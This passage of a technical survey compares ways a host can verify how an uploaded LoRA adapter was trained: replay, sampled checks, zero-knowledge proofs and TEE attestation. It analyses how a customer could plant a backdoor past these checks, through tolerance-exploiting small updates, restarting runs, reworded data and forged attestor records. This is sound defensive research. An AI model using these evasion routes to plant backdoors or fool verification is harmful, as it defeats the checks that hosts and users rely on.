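Donaghy and colleagues used a later version of RepOps to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. They also fixed the order in which the 48 GPUs combined their results, and made the sequence of training examples independent of the number of GPUs. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can rerun a step on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and check whether the result matches exactly. One person couldn't practically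 repeat all 80,957 steps, so the team proposes dividing the work among many volunteers.

Rhyner and colleagues make the sums exact, so the order of addition does not need to be fixed. Their system, CertiSum, works with a 4-bit number format. Products of such short numbers have few digits, so the GPU's 32-bit running total can often hold their sum without rounding. In one test, this was possible for 99.2% of the results, whatever the order of addition. CertiSum uses quick checks to identify results that are certain to be exact and calculates the others with slower, exact methods. In a 200-step test with an eight-billion-parameter model, an AMD GPU and an Nvidia GPU produced identical training states.

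Badash and colleagues instead leave the customer's training program unchanged. The host simulates the customer's GPU on an ordinary processor and only needs to know which type of GPU it was. Their simulator matched real GPUs in all 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices. They have not yet combined it with the other operations in a full model, so a host can't yet use it to replay an adapter's training.

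The following table compares the training time of these methods with that of ordinary training. The baselines differ, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| Method | Hardware on which results match | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core's deterministic mode | Same setup | 1.02× |
| Rounding logs | Three Nvidia GPU types | 1.2–1.4× |
| RepOps, LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter Llama | Different Nvidia GPUs | 2.26× |
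| OPEN-1B | Nvidia GPUs, ordinary processors, Apple GPUs | 5.2–6.8× |
| CertiSum, larger inputs | Nvidia and AMD GPUs | 1.12–1.61× |

Arun and colleagues' LoRA test is closest to the running example, but it used 32-bit numbers, and many developers train in 16 bits. CertiSum is faster but works only for training in its 4-bit format.

### The cost of rerunning everything

For each token, a model performs about two operations per weight to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Passing the gradient back through the model takes about two more. Full training needs another two to compute how each weight should change, but LoRA skips these for the frozen base weights. The small adapter adds very little. Replaying the Llama run therefore takes about

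4 × 8 billion weights × 15 million tokens = 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

Donaghy and colleagues measured about 400 trillion operations per second on each GPU with ordinary PyTorch. At that speed, the replay would take 20 minutes on one GPU. Fine-tuning programs are often less efficient, and reproducible arithmetic can slow them further. If the replay took 6.8 times as long, as in the slowest OPEN-1B comparison, it would finish in about 2.3 hours.

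A host that replays the training has in effect done the fine-tuning itself, since it has the data, program and settings and has produced its own adapter. It could discard the customer's upload and serve its own adapter instead, and then the two would not need to match. Rounding differences would usually be harmless, and the customer could test the host's version before accepting it. The customer would still benefit from training elsewhere first, because they could try many datasets and settings in private and send the host only the final choice.

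When the adapter is small and the host is allowed to see the data, this is simpler and safer than any proof of training. The host still has to decide whether the declared data and program are acceptable, as it does when it fine-tunes a model for a customer.

### When full replay is not possible

Some customers can't give the host what it needs for a replay. A hospital might be allowed to have its patient records screened on its own premises but not to send them to the host. A company might regard its loss function or training program as a trade secret. The base model might also be private, and Srivastava and colleagues note that their method works only with auditors who are allowed to see the weights.

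Reinforcement learning can depend on things outside the computer, such as search results or the answers of human testers. The customer would have to record these for the host to reuse, and the host could not check the recordings by rerunning the training.

Large training runs require too much computation to replay in full. OPEN-1B is small by current standards, but training it took 27.8 days on 48 GPUs, or more than three and a half years of GPU time. A host that received a model like this could realistically replay only a sample of the training steps.

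### The odds of catching a false step

Suppose the host checks each step independently with probability p, and the customer has falsified k steps. The host misses any one false step with probability 1 − p, and misses all of them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This formula assumes that the customer has already committed to the record and that a false step always fails the host's check. Exact replay makes the second assumption realistic, whereas a check that allows a tolerance could let a false step pass.

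| False steps | Chance of detection when checking 1% | Share of steps to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 95% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 45% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 26% |
| 75 | 53% | 3.9% |
| 300 | 95% | 1% |

Checking 1% of the steps will probably miss the five false ones in the running example. If the customer instead mixes the hidden examples into 75 ordinary batches, one in each, the chance of detection rises to 53%, even though mixing helped the customer against the memorization tests.

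If the host checks a fixed share of the steps, the length of the run doesn't affect its chance of catching a given number of false ones. When it checks 1%, five false steps are as hard to find among a million as among 1,875.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma designed their system, Training Witnesses, to make such random checks practical for larger models. Saving every checkpoint would take too much storage, so the system records a small fingerprint of the weights before and after each step. It also records hashes of the training batch and the optimizer's state, such as AdamW's running averages.

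To compute the fingerprint, the system multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed, narrow matrix Q and hashes the result:

fingerprint = hash(θQ)

The fingerprint condenses each row of weights into a few numbers. A change δ to a row leaves those numbers the same only if δQ = 0. Liu and Sharma prove that if Q has l columns, such a change must alter at least l + 1 weights in the row. A customer therefore can't edit one or two weights without changing the fingerprint, unless Q has only one column.

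After recording a step, the system derives a random number from a hash of the record and uses it to decide whether to replay the step, so the trainer can't know beforehand which steps will be checked. To replay a step, the system restores the earlier weights and runs the declared training program on the recorded batch. It then compares the new fingerprint, the complete optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the record. All this happens on the trainer's own machine during training. The host later receives a signed chain of records and checks it without repeating the training.

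The soundness theorem limits the chance that a record with at least k false steps will pass:

Pr(pass) ≤ (1 − p · g/N)ᵏ

Here p is the probability of replaying a step, N is the number of weights in the model, and g is the smallest number of weights that a customer could change without affecting the fingerprint. The full version adds a tiny term for the chance of breaking the cryptography. If a false step shows up in the fingerprint or the optimizer state, a replay will always catch it, and the limit becomes (1 − p)ᵏ, as in the sampling formula above.

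The theorem guarantees very little in the worst case, so the 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ odds may not hold against every possible attack. Suppose the fingerprint reduces a row of 4,096 weights to 41 numbers. A customer could then change 42 weights in that row without changing the fingerprint. In an adapter with 41.9 million weights, the one weight that the system compares would be among those 42 only about once in a million replays. This is probably not a practical way to install a backdoor, since training on hidden examples normally changes far more weights.

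Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. They replaced, added and removed training sequences while the system checked 1% of the steps. The detection rates closely matched the theory, and detection was nearly certain at levels of tampering that earlier research had found effective for poisoning a model. However, they spread the changes evenly over the run, which made many steps false, so the result doesn't apply to a customer with only five false steps.

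The researchers also attacked the fingerprint directly. They started with an honestly trained model and tried to change its responses to chosen text by moving the weights only in directions that the fingerprint should not register. The fingerprint detected every attempt they report.

Besides the slowdown of at most 1.19 times, the system increased memory use by a factor of at most 1.11 for the two-billion-parameter model. Liu and Sharma measured both on two GPUs, where the system could copy data while the GPUs were waiting to communicate. Training an adapter on a single GPU would have no such pauses, so the overhead could be higher.

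A customer might also restart training until the random checks miss every false step. Liu and Sharma respond that each attempt needs a new registration, that an abandoned run counts as a failure, and that repeating a large run is too expensive. The last argument doesn't hold for the Llama adapter. Even with 300 false steps, about one run in 20 would pass, and 20 runs of 20 minutes take less than seven hours, so the host would have to limit the number of attempts.

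The greatest weakness for a host is the attestor, the scrambled program that signs the records. It runs on the customer's computer, and Liu and Sharma assume the customer can't tamper with it. Anyone who extracted its signing keys could sign a false record that passed every check. Part of the system also runs in the same Python process as the customer's code, and Liu and Sharma describe its protection there as "best-effort".

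The researchers tested this defense by giving a copy of the software to an AI agent, which failed to forge a record in eight hours. They acknowledge that this was not a full security audit. A determined customer could spend much longer on the attack and, if it succeeded, could forge records for any number of models.

For an adapter, the host can do the replays itself instead of relying on the attestor. The customer would commit to the weights and optimizer state after every step, and the host would then choose which steps to request. This works only if the host is allowed to see the data. For secret data, Liu and Sharma's security proof assumes a stronger version of their system, in which a cryptographic proof shows that the attestor ran correctly, but the speeds they report are for the version with scrambled code.

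## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A host can replay the Llama adapter's training in a few hours, but only if the customer shares the data. A hospital that is not allowed to share its patient records could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show where its weights came from. It would keep the records, train the adapter itself, and send the host a file that it could not feasibly have produced unless it had trained the adapter as claimed.

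Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, call this a zero-knowledge proof of training, or zkPoT. The customer commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that the declared training algorithm produced this model from this dataset. The host receives the two commitments, the proof, and the specification of the algorithm, such as the number of steps and the learning rate. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, define the properties that any zero-knowledge proof needs:

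- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest customer can produce a proof that the host accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a customer with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a proof accepted.
- Zero knowledge: the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

### Turning a training step into equations

Proof systems of this kind handle additions and multiplications of whole numbers, and most of a training step consists of these. For a layer with input X, weights W and output Z, the equations are

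Z = XW

G_X = G_Z Wᵀ

G_W = Xᵀ G_Z

W′ = W − ηG_W

The first equation is the forward pass. In the backward pass, G_Z is the gradient for the layer's output. The second equation passes the gradient back to the previous layer, and the third gives the gradient for the weights. The last is the basic weight update with learning rate η. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses equations like these for every layer and every step.

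Weights are fractions, so the customer first multiplies them by a fixed scale factor and rounds. With zkDL's factor of 2¹⁶, 0.25 becomes 16,384. The product of two scaled numbers contains the factor twice, so the program has to divide and round again after each multiplication. Division is not one of the available operations. The customer instead supplies the answer and proves that it fits. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, show that b is a/c rounded to the nearest whole number by finding a remainder r such that

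2a + c = 2cb + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

For 17/5, the answer 3 works with a remainder of 9, because 39 = 30 + 9. The answer 4 would need a remainder of −1, which is not allowed. Rounding down would be simpler, but it lowered the accuracy of the paper's image classifiers by up to 11.3 percentage points.

Neural networks also contain steps such as ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For each number Z, zkDL has the customer supply its absolute value Z′ and a sign S, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. The proof then covers three equations:

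Z = Z′(2S − 1)

output = Z′S

G_Z = G_output · S

If Z is −3, then Z′ is 3 and S is 0, so the output is zero and no gradient passes back. The proof must also establish that S is always 0 or 1. If the programmer forgot that condition, a customer could claim Z′ = 1 and S = 2 for Z = 3, and the output would be 2 instead of 3. Soundness applies only to the equations the programmer wrote, so a host would need experts to check that none are missing.

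Softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, is harder to prove because it uses exponentials. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues handle the exponentials with a table of precomputed values, and the customer proves that each input-output pair appears in the table. More precise arithmetic needs larger tables, which slow down the proof.

### Checking the equations and linking the steps

The customer commits to all the numbers in the equations. Random multipliers, chosen after the commitment, then combine millions of equations into one weighted sum. If any equation is false, the sum will almost certainly be wrong, because the multipliers come from a range of roughly 2²⁵⁵ numbers. A method called sumcheck lets the customer prove the value of such a sum without the host adding up the terms. Many systems compute the multipliers from a hash of the commitments, so the customer can produce the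 proof without waiting for the host.

The committed weights at the end of one step are the starting weights of the next, so the steps form a chain. Recursion lets a host check one proof instead of 1,875 separate ones. Verifying a proof is a calculation, so the customer can include it among the equations for the next step. The proof for step 900 then shows that step 900 is correct and that a valid proof exists for the 899 steps before it. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas et al., 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that works this way, so its proof stays the same size however long the training runs.

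If the equations describe the training exactly, the host doesn't have to allow for numerical differences, because different GPUs get the same result when they add whole numbers. The host also doesn't have to choose which steps to check. A step that used one of the 25 hidden examples would not satisfy the equations for the committed dataset, so the customer couldn't complete the chain.

The customer has to train in this whole-number arithmetic from the start, or repeat the training in it, because the proof doesn't cover an earlier run in floating-point arithmetic. The loss of accuracy can be small. On three image datasets, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' models were 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points less accurate than models trained in the usual way.

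### What it costs to prove the steps

Garg and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input feature, on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. In their method, the customer simulates a group of parties who jointly run the training on secret fragments of the data. The customer commits to what each party saw, and the verifier inspects what a few randomly chosen parties saw. Training took about one second. Proving it took 518 seconds, plus 3,690 seconds for data checks that the customer could reuse for another model. They did not time a preparation phase that needs neither the data nor the model.

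They suggest that even this simple case could be useful for fine-tuning, since some developers train only a small classifier on the outputs of a large model. A LoRA adapter doesn't fit that pattern because it changes layers throughout the model.

Kaizen can prove the training of a neural network. Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested it on VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million weights, using batches of 16 images. Their preprint reports that each step took 22 minutes to prove, while Liang and colleagues cite a later figure of about 15 minutes. Proving 1,875 steps would take about 29 days at 22 minutes a step, or about 20 days at 15 minutes. The host would need only 103 milliseconds to verify the proof.

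Those 20 days are for the small image network. The Llama adapter has about four times as many trainable weights as VGG-11 has in total, and the proof must also cover the forward and backward passes through the eight billion frozen base weights.

zkDL appears far faster, at less than a second per step for a network of the same size. That figure depends on how many steps the customer proves together. Sun and colleagues stack the numbers from many steps and prove the same kind of equation for all of them at once. With 16 or more steps in a stack, proving took about 0.85 seconds per step on an A100 GPU. It took about 6 seconds when they proved each step separately, and 45 to 49 seconds when they also proved the layers one after another.

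At the fastest rate, proving 1,875 steps would take 27 minutes. Verification would take nearly six minutes, because zkDL's verification time grows with the number of steps. The comparison with Kaizen is also uneven because zkDL was tested on a perceptron, which uses each weight once per example, while an image network like VGG-11 applies the same weights at many positions in the image.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that neither Kaizen nor zkDL implemented softmax, which language models use in every attention layer to weigh earlier tokens and again to predict the next token. Their system, ZkAudit, includes softmax in the final prediction and can start from a public pretrained model, as fine-tuning does. For MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, proving one training step on a single image took 48 to 328 seconds, depending on the precision. They estimate that proving an entire fine-tuning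 run could cost as little as $282 with accuracy within 1% of normal, but they did not generate all the proofs for such a run.

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) avoids proving every training step by proving that the finished model is close to the best possible one for its data. The method suits simple models with a single optimum, so it would be little help with an adapter.

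### Proofs that leave out the training

Some faster systems for language models prove a different statement. In zkLLMPoT, the trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses test texts, so the trainer can't tune the model to them. The trainer then proves what score the committed model gets on those texts.

This proof covers only the forward pass, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on how long the model was trained. Liang and colleagues measured the main operations separately, and together these took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Although the system's name includes "proof of training", its proof contains no information about which data the trainer used. A host that holds the weights can run such tests itself, and they may complement a provenance check.

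Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, aim to link a model's response to an authorized dataset without proving the training. A trusted authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of the dataset that includes its root hash. The model's provider then proves four things:

1. The authority's signature on the description is valid.
2. The committed weight changes equal the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights.
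3. For each layer, the provider correctly multiplied the weight changes by a list of pseudorandom numbers and added up the results. The numbers depend on secret values used in the commitments to the signature and description.
4. A hash correctly ties the description to the user's question and the model's response.

None of the four statements involves a gradient or a training example. A customer could get a harmless dataset signed, train on a different one, and prove all four statements truthfully, since any weights can be subtracted from the base weights and multiplied by a list of numbers. Namazi and colleagues say a valid proof implies that the dataset influenced the model, but their formal soundness test counts a proof as forged only if it contains a signature on a description the authority never signed. The customer's signature is genuine, so the proof would not count as forged.

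ZKPROV's proofs took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds on a laptop for a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on 800 medical examples. These timings need checking, because Namazi and colleagues give exactly the same figures for 8, 16 and 32 layers with one dataset as for one, two and three datasets with 8 layers.

### A claimed proof for adapters

Akgül and colleagues report that their system, Verifiable Fine-Tuning, proves every AdamW step of LoRA training, including the choice of batches from a committed dataset, which is the result a host would most want. They report that proving a step on a multi-GPU server takes 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. At the slower rate, proving the Llama adapter's 1,875 steps would take about 16 hours, and the host could verify the final 4.1 MB proof in under 0.2 seconds.

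The evidence is too thin to rely on. Akgül and colleagues name neither the base model nor its size, although both largely determine how much computation a proof takes. They describe their proof software only as a modern system of a general type and don't link to their code. Their numbers also conflict. At their stated batch size of 64, one epoch, or full pass through the 200,000 examples, takes about 3,125 steps, yet they report results for epochs of 10,000 steps.

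The speed is also hard to reconcile with other work. Liang and colleagues needed at least 41 seconds for the main operations of a forward pass through a model of just over a billion weights on a 512-token text. A batch of 64 texts of 2,048 tokens each contains 256 times as many tokens, and a training step also needs a backward pass and an update. Different hardware and a very small base model might explain some of the gap. Akgül and colleagues attribute their speed to training only the adapter, but the proof still has to cover the calculations through the frozen weights.

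Even if the system works as described, it reintroduces a tolerance for error. Akgül and colleagues approximate softmax and accept a training step if each updated value is within a fixed tolerance of the calculated one. By default, the tolerance includes 0.003 for softmax errors. AdamW typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, and Namazi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for their Llama model. If the tolerance applies directly to the weights, as the description suggests, this allowance is about 60 times the size of a typical update. A customer could then push the adapter toward weights trained on hidden data, as in the infinitesimal-update attack on proof-of-learning. Akgül and colleagues say that checking every step prevents this, but the earlier attack also stayed within proof-of-learning's tolerance at every step.

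The table compares what these systems prove. The hardware and models differ too much for the times to serve as a ranking.

| System | What it proves | Model tested | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkPoT, Garg and colleagues | Every training step | Logistic regression, 1,024 features | 70 min per run, plus preparation | Under 350 MB per run | 27 s per run, plus preparation |
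| Kaizen, Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Every training step | VGG-11, 10 million weights | 22 min per step | 1.36 MB per run | 0.1 s per run |
| zkDL, Sun and colleagues | Every training step | Perceptron, 10 million weights | 0.85 s per step in large stacks | 8.2 kB per step, mostly commitments | 0.18 s per step |
| ZkAudit, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Training steps, then chosen facts about the data or model | MobileNet v2 | 48–328 s per image | 9 kB per image | 0.01 s per image |
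| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, Akgül and colleagues | Every adapter step, within a tolerance (claimed) | Not named | 16.8–31.2 s per step | 4.1 MB per run | 0.18 s per run |
| ZKPROV, Namazi and colleagues | A signature on the dataset's description, and arithmetic on the weight changes | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8–1.5 s per response | – | 0.4–1.1 s per response |
| zkLLMPoT, Liang and colleagues | The model's score on chosen texts | Up to 13 billion weights | 41–131 s for the main operations | – | Under 0.5 s |

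### Screening a dataset that the host can't see

A perfect proof of training would show the host that the dataset behind a certain commitment produced the adapter, but not what the dataset contains. If the host has already screened the data, it can compare the commitments, but it could also replay the training with far less computation than the proof requires. The proof is most useful when the data are secret, and the customer then also has to prove that the data passed a screen.

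One approach is to prove that every training example comes from an approved list. In *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training*, a bank publishes a commitment to its list of authorized records. The trainer commits to the training data and later proves that each training step was correct and that each record is on the bank's list. The training proof covers only linear and logistic regression. The check against the list uses a zero-knowledge set, which lets the owner of a committed list prove that an item is or isn't on it without revealing the other items.

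A Merkle tree can serve the same purpose. The customer proves that they know a path from each example to the root of the approved list, without revealing either. Akgül and colleagues use such hidden paths to prove that each batch came from the committed dataset, and report that this adds about 6% to the proving time. An approved list works well if the customer selects examples from a large pool that someone has already screened, but it doesn't help with examples the customer has just written.

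The customer can also prove that no training example is on a list of banned documents. The list's owner hashes every document, sorts the hashes and commits to the sorted list. Suppose the hashes have three digits and two neighboring entries are 214 and 377. An example whose hash is 305 can't be on the list, because no entry falls between those two. The customer proves this for every example while keeping the hashes secret.

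This check detects only exact copies. To detect near copies, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare features, the lists of numbers a model computes to describe an image. In their copyright audit, the trainer proves that the features of every training image differ enough from those of a protected work. Auditing a dataset of 1,020 flower pictures cost $108, or about 10 cents per image.

ZkAudit can in principle prove the result of any function of the data, including a classifier for harmful text. With a classifier of a little over a billion weights, proving the results for the 10,000 examples would take about five to seven days, if each 500-token example took the 41 to 59 seconds that Liang and colleagues measured. A smaller classifier would take less time to prove but would probably miss more harmful text.

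The customer would also need a copy of the classifier to produce the proof, and could privately rewrite harmful examples until they passed. The host wouldn't notice because it couldn't read the data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't protect against poisoned data, which an attacker has manipulated to change the model's behavior. Still, the commitment lets the host later ask for a proof that the same dataset passes a better classifier or contains nothing from a new banned list.

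It may be simpler for an independent reviewer whom the host trusts to visit the hospital, screen the records and sign the dataset's Merkle root. The hospital would then prove that the dataset with this root produced the adapter. ZKPROV's signature check would be useful here if combined with a real proof of training. A program inside a TEE could also screen the records and sign the root, so that no outside person would have to see the data.

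## Training inside attested hardware

The hospital could also train the adapter inside a TEE, where the machine's operator can't read the memory or change the running program. The host would then only have to confirm which program ran, instead of repeating the training or checking a long mathematical proof. That program would report which data it used.

### The example adapter, step by step

Suppose the hospital has a server whose processor and GPU both support TEEs, and the host has published a training program that it will accept. The two sides then go through six steps:

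1. The server loads the program into protected memory, and the processor hashes what it loaded. Engineers call this hash the measurement.
2. The program creates a new signing key. The processor then uses its own built-in key to sign a statement, called a quote, that contains the measurement, the program's public key and a random number that the host has just sent.
3. The host checks the quote. A chain of certificates links the processor's key to its manufacturer, such as Intel. The random number shows that the quote is not a copy from an earlier run, and the measurement must match that of the published program.
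4. The program reads the 10,000 examples, the 16 GB of base weights and the settings, and hashes each file as it reads it.
5. It sets the adapter's starting values, trains for 1,875 steps and hashes the finished adapter. It then signs a certificate that lists all the hashes.
6. The hospital uploads the adapter and the certificate. The host checks the signature with the public key from step 2. It compares the hashes with those of the screened dataset, Meta's published weights and the uploaded file.

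As with an independent training service, hidden examples or a later edit to the adapter would cause a hash mismatch. The host doesn't rerun any of the training, so it doesn't need a rounding-error tolerance that a customer could exploit. This assumes that customers can't extract the hardware's key or tamper with its firmware, even on a machine they own.

### What the hardware's signature covers

The processor hashes the protected memory only at launch, before the program opens the dataset. A program that trained without hashing its data would still get a valid quote. The host can rely on the dataset's hash only if someone has read the program and confirmed that it hashes everything it trains on.

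*LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) is a system of this kind built on Intel's SGX, a TEE that protects a single program. It uses Gramine, which runs ordinary Python software inside SGX. Gramine includes the hashes of "trusted" files in the measurement, so changing the training code or its libraries changes the measurement. Gramine also lets the program open "allowed" files without checking them.

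Laminator's file-reading function copies each file into protected memory and hashes it in the same pass, so the operator can't substitute another file between hashing and training. The certificate covers the dataset, the model's architecture, the training settings and the finished model. It has no entries for the base weights or the adapter's starting values, so a host would have to add them.

Laminator's verifier keeps a list of approved program measurements and the kind of statement each program may issue. A program approved to measure accuracy therefore can't issue a training certificate.

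Laminator's hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to the training time, and 0.01% or less with the larger datasets. At the hashing speeds Duddu and colleagues measured, Llama's base weights would take between half a minute and three minutes to hash. But these percentages are relative to training that already runs inside SGX on an ordinary processor, and such training is very slow. A text classifier with fewer than two million weights took 59 hours to train on 37,500 film reviews.

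AICert, which Mithril Security developed with the Future of Life Institute, instead uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that stores hashes of the software a machine loads. AICert uses the TPM to issue a certificate that binds a model's weights to the training code and data. This works with ordinary GPUs, but a TPM doesn't isolate the software while it runs. The host would also have to trust whoever operates the server, so the certificate would be stronger evidence if a cloud company ran the server than if the customer ran it.

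In 2024, EQTY Lab, a provenance software company, announced a system called Verifiable Compute with Intel and Nvidia. It uses TEEs to sign records of the data and code used in AI training and inference (running a finished model). Before relying on such a record, a host would have to check, as with Laminator, whether the software that writes it captures every input to the training.

### The cost of a confidential GPU

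The Llama adapter needs a GPU. In one test from *Trusting What You Cannot See*, training an image classifier in a processor's TEE took 31 times as long as on an ordinary GPU.

Some recent Nvidia GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the TEE to the GPU. A protected virtual machine on the main processor controls the GPU, and the hardware encrypts the data passing between them. The host then checks two signed statements, one about the virtual machine and one about the GPU. The virtual machine contains an operating system as well as the training program, so the host has more software to approve than with SGX.

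*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs with confidential computing on and off, using one server with eight B200 GPUs. Calculations inside a GPU ran at almost normal speed. The delays came from sending encrypted commands and data between the processor and the GPUs, and from one GPU to another.

For inference on one GPU, the slowdown from confidential mode depended mainly on the software. A standard serving program normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the GPU had to wait for each copy, which reduced output by 34% to 39%. Software that avoids this wait and sends commands in large groups lost less than 1%. Training on eight GPUs with 16-bit numbers took 10% to 13% longer, almost entirely because the GPUs had to encrypt the data they sent each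 other.

An earlier study found far higher costs for training on several GPUs. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, emulated the encryption with their own GPU code, because Nvidia had not yet released suitable drivers. In their setup, each GPU held a full copy of the model, and the GPUs exchanged gradients many times per training step. With n GPUs and k exchanges, each GPU performs

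4 × k × (n − 1)

encryptions and decryptions per step. GPT-2 XL, the largest model they tested, needed 142 exchanges, which comes to 1,704 operations on each of four GPUs. Its training took 41.6 times as long as without encryption. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced this to about three times.

| Job | Hardware | Cost of protection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, standard software | One B200 | 34–39% less output per second | Asad and Grunseid |
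| Inference, adjusted software | One B200 | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Inference, large model with long answers | Four or eight B200s | 1.5% or about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training, 16-bit | Eight B200s | 10–13% longer | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training, 8-bit | Eight B200s | 24% longer | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training, standard settings | Four GPUs, emulated | 8.7 times as long on average | Lee and colleagues |

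The two training studies divided the work among GPUs differently, so their results are not directly comparable. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption slowed joint operations between real B200s by only about 10%, so the emulation probably overstates the slowdown on current hardware. Training adapters also requires less communication. GPUs training copies of the Llama adapter would exchange about 84 MB of gradients per step, whereas Lee and colleagues mention transfers of up to 6 GB for GPT-2.

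Neither study gives a figure for the running example on a single B200. The main added delay would be about 12 microseconds for each command sent to the GPU. If the training run takes 20 minutes without protection, each step takes 0.64 seconds. A step with 5,000 commands, which is a guess, would take 0.06 seconds longer, or about 9%, if none of the delay overlapped with other work. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation and startup take, which could matter more in such a short run.

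### Spot-checking an ordinary GPU

Many customers have GPUs without a confidential mode. A small TEE on the main processor can still check such a GPU's work by recomputing part of it.

*GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) describes a system in which an SGX program chooses each batch and a GPU computes the gradient. The SGX program then clips the gradient (caps its size) and updates the weights itself. Someone who controls the GPU can submit false gradients but can't edit the weights directly, and clipping limits how much each false gradient can change them. While the GPU continues training, the SGX program recomputes a random selection of earlier steps.

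It can check some of this work without repeating it. Suppose the GPU says that the product of two large matrices, A and B, is C. The TEE draws a random vector x and tests whether

A(Bx) = Cx

For N × N matrices, this check takes on the order of N² operations instead of N³, and a wrong answer is very unlikely to pass. The shortcut made checking 2.2 times as fast for one family of image networks and 1.2 times as fast for another.

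Asvadishirehjini and colleagues report that GOAT trains 2 to 20 times faster than a TEE alone and detects backdoor attacks with high probability. In their experiments on small image classifiers, tight clipping forced attackers to falsify many steps. They say that checking 10% of the steps would have a more than 99.9% chance of detecting an attack that falsified five steps out of 100,000, but the sampling formula gives only 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. To reach 99.9%, the TEE would have to check about 75% of the steps.

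When training ends, GOAT signs a hash that combines the hashes of the weights and the dataset with a version number and the client's key. GOAT is designed for an honest client who supplies the data and distrusts the cloud company that owns the GPU. For uploaded weights, the customer supplies both the data and the GPU, so the host would have to add its own screening.

AFTUNE, the system in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, is meant for models that don't fit in a TEE's memory. The GPU trains normally and records the values that pass between groups of layers, along with regular checkpoints. These records divide the run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. A TEE can later recompute any one block. Neighboring blocks share their recorded values, so if every block is correct, the whole run is too.

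With four layers and eight steps per block, the Llama adapter's training run would have 1,880 blocks. In AFTUNE's LoRA test on the same base model, recording made training 16% to 17% slower and used about 115 GB of storage for every 2,048 examples. The adapter's run processes 30,000 examples over three epochs, so its records would fill about 1.7 TB. Checking a block took 34 seconds in the test, so checking all 1,880 would take about 18 hours in one TEE, or less with several in parallel.

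To find poisoned data with less work, AFTUNE recommends checking only the blocks that contain the first layers, where the training examples enter. By its calculation, if a tenth of the data is poisoned, checking 10% of these blocks detects it 97.8% of the time. The Llama run has 235 such blocks, so the TEE could check all of them in a little over two hours. However, a customer who expected this could compute the first layers honestly and substitute the hidden examples' intermediate values in later layers. To be sure of detecting the substitution, the host would have to include the later blocks in the check.

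AFTUNE also allows for rounding differences. Its designers found that planting a backdoor by editing the weights took a change far larger than those differences, but they tested only edits made all at once. A customer could divide a change among all 235 groups of steps.

The most recent design, from *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026), addresses this problem by keeping a running total of the discrepancies that the TEE finds between the GPU's gradients and its own. Even a discrepancy small enough to pass adds to the total, and the run fails if the total exceeds a limit. The TEE decides whether to check a step only after the GPU has submitted its gradient, and it issues the final certificate only after finishing every check.

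This limits the many small moves that defeated proof-of-learning, but it doesn't rule them out. The TEE checks only some of the steps, so the limit on the whole run is probabilistic. A run with more than about 5.5 units of hidden change in one family of language models, or 9.5 in another, had at most a 5% chance of passing. The designers estimate that one unit moves the model about as far as one completely falsified step, so the five steps' worth of hidden training in the running example could fit within the limit.

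Ge and colleagues deliberately tolerate a few false steps. Their system certifies differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training to limit what a model reveals about any one person. A company might leave out the noise to get a more accurate model, but in the team's tests, up to 50 false steps usually improved accuracy very little. A customer planting a backdoor has a different aim and may need fewer steps.

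At a 10% checking rate, language-model training took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than on the GPU alone. Training entirely inside the processor's TEE would have taken 8.0 to 9.2 times as long. The models were much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, and recomputation takes more work as models grow. For the largest models tested, raising the rate to 15% made training 26% to 30% slower on two of the tasks. Even that rate would catch at least one of five false steps only 56% of the time.

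A host that is allowed to see the data could replay every training step and avoid these odds. For secret data, a confidential GPU is the stronger choice because the attested program controls every step.

### Screening data inside the TEE

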